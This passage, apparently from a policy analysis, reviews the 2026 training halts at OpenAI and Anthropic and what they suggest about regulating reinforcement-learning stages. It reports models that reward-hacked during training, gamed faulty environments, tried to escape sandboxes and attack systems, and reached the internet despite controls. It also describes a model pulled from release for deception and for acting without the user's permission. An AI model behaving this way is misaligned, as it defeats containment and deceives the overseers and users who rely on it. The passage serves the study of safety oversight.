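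On 18 August, engineers still had to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems. The large RL run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said on 1 September that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The larger runs OpenAI had delayed were for future versions of Astra, and it began releasing the current version in September.

### Anthropic's halts

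Anthropic had interrupted its RL twice before the summer. In February, during RL for Mythos Preview, its staff noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task properly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned the behaviour, changed the tasks, and resumed training. Anthropic lost three days of training. It would lose far more by going back to an earlier checkpoint if nobody noticed the problem until late in a run.

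In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. An RL environment is the setting in which a model trains, including the task, tools and scoring. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could game, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Anthropic did not report stopping the training runs that used the environments.

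After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused its unreleased models' higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It also paused outside cyber evaluations of those models and, briefly, its own. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review or an updated classifier, a program that detects and blocks attempts to escape. Anthropic told Axios that it had wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

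OpenAI stopped RL for a group of models, while Anthropic stopped it for a group of tasks. Anthropic's models could presumably keep learning from the lower-risk tasks during the halt.

### The September halt and its date

OpenAI's widest halt came in September, after a model in training got onto the internet despite controls meant to prevent it. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the company incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. ChatGPT kept running. OpenAI resumed RL and internal inference on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

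A short Reuters report by Jaspreet Singh dates the incident to 2 September, which is almost certainly a mistake, possibly a typo for 20 September. IANS gives 20 September, and so does TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which links to OpenAI's own report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that work resumed 11 days after the pause began, and counting back from 1 October also gives 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a fuller version of the Reuters story, gives only the month.

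Most of the halted work may have stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI halted the affected run on 20 September, but it says it decided on the wider pause "subsequently", and it announced that pause around 25 September. If it made the decision just before the announcement, the wider pause lasted about six days.

### What the companies said about pretraining

Neither company reported halting a pretraining run. OpenAI's August post refers to safeguards at every stage of training but never mentions pretraining by name. The halts it describes involved RL, evaluation and inference. *Path to Astra* mentions pretraining only as a stage at which OpenAI had worked on the model's alignment.

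Anthropic's post mentions pretraining only in connection with staffing. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, which may have slowed the work they left. But this reassignment was part of a security effort that began in April, not a response to the July incidents, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer.

OpenAI's September statement is harder to interpret. If "with tool-use" describes only the inference, OpenAI paused all training of its most capable models, including any pretraining. If the phrase describes the whole list, it paused only training in which models use tools, which in practice means RL. TechSpot's report fits the broader reading, while the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *OpenAI приостановила обучение своих самых мощных моделей* (2026), chose the narrower one. The narrower reading is more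 likely because OpenAI listed RL and internal inference as the work that resumed on 1 October, but the wording doesn't rule out a halt to pretraining.

Later the same month, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go ahead without asking the user for permission. The company described this as a separate case from the training pause. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to do more RL on the same base model. OpenAI therefore gave up on one result of post-training but kept the base model, and a ban on new pretraining would not have interfered with that plan.

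### What the halts cost, and what ended them

OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total for either. Its only specific figure was for monitoring, which it estimated adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. Monitoring adds less to a whole RL run, because updating the weights isn't inference. If generating rollouts takes 73 per cent of the chip time, as in the earlier example, monitoring every rollout adds about 15 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

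The monitoring covers all RL and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools. The halts delayed work once, but OpenAI will bear the burden of monitoring on every such run.

Anthropic described what it gave up mainly in terms of staff. Its spring security effort took about 150 engineers away from product work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

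The companies set these conditions for resuming:

| Halted work | Condition for resuming | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: inference with tools in research clusters | OpenAI finds that the individual workload can run safely | In stages |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | New safety and security requirements are in place | 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | A new classifier is running, or a person has reviewed the environment | Mostly by 31 August |
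| OpenAI: September halt | OpenAI confirms that it has closed the gap and tests the system further | 1 October |

These conditions mostly concern whether the company can contain a model and notice when it misbehaves, and none of them refers to an amount of compute. OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment before it began its largest run.

In each case the company judged for itself whether it had met the condition. Before the October restart, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, and it closed the routes to the internet that they found. The day before OpenAI announced the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times the evaluators had not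 verified the fixes.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September, while the wider halt was still in force, OpenAI proposed a more general condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an organised and evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate a run, and investigations of misbehaviour.

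This proposal applies to the stage that a pretraining stop would miss. If a regulator had to accept the safety case, the proposal would work much like the MIRI draft's approval requirement, but approval would depend on evidence about the particular run as well as its size. OpenAI did not go that far, calling full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and saying it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

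The September incident had already shown a weakness in safety cases. OpenAI wrote in its incident report that its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but a reviewer might have accepted it because the fault was in the system rather than the document. Still, writing the assumption down gave OpenAI a clear reason to stop once it failed, without having to wait for proof of serious harm.

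By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process and decided that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Under its new process, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so all of this supervision is still internal.

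### Whether the danger came from the later stages

Both companies identified their RL environments as a source of the problem, Fortune (2026) reported in September. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that models had exploited or could exploit by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

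Because the comparison starts from a single model, it is good evidence that RL can produce this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary RL does so, since Anthropic chose only faulty environments and another language model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause. In OpenAI's September incident, the scoring had correctly penalised the behaviour, so a badly designed reward can't be the whole explanation there.

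The incidents that prompted the summer halts also happened during evaluations in which the models had tools. A model in pretraining has no tools, so it has little opportunity to break into anything, and it makes sense that companies worried about break-ins stopped RL and tool-using inference. A company worried that a model knew too much about making pathogens might have looked at its pretraining data instead. The halts show where this danger appeared, but not which stage contributed most to the models' ability to hack.

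### What a regulator could take from the halts

The halts are evidence against the objection that the later stages can't be regulated because nobody can tell where an RL run begins and ends. OpenAI separated RL on models it planned to release from its other training, and Anthropic switched off individual environments. Both companies kept serving customers. Regulators could use the same categories in a rule if they had the companies' records and enough access to check them.

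Outside officials would have had much less information. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only as part of a general account of its safeguards, and announced the October restart 22 days after it happened. A regulator relying on these announcements could not have checked that the work had stopped or objected before it restarted.

Even OpenAI's own staff had difficulty stopping a run promptly. Under rules the company published in August, they were expected to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In the September incident, TechSpot reports, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI has not published the size of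 the run. If it used 100,000 chips at R1-Zero's efficiency, it would have performed almost 3 × 10²³ FLOP in those two and a half hours, nearly three times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

The companies also wanted to stop, at least for a while. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that the aim should be to give laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). All the halts of 2026 were voluntary and lasted days or weeks, and nothing obliged a company to continue one if a competitor was about to overtake it. A legally required halt would have to stop companies that disagreed with it, and might have to last for years.

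Anthropic similarly distinguished its own pauses from a slowdown of the whole field. It described the pauses as one company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed. It argued that slowing the whole field would require coordination between governments and industry that outsiders could verify, and it wanted a mechanism for this as soon as possible.

The halts are also poor evidence against a pretraining stop. A ban on new pretraining that began in July 2026 would not have affected the models involved in that month's incidents, which had already been pretrained, though a ban that began several years earlier might have prevented their base models from existing. The companies were trying to gain time to repair their containment and monitoring, not to limit how capable their models could become, so the halts did not test whether stopping pretraining would limit capability.
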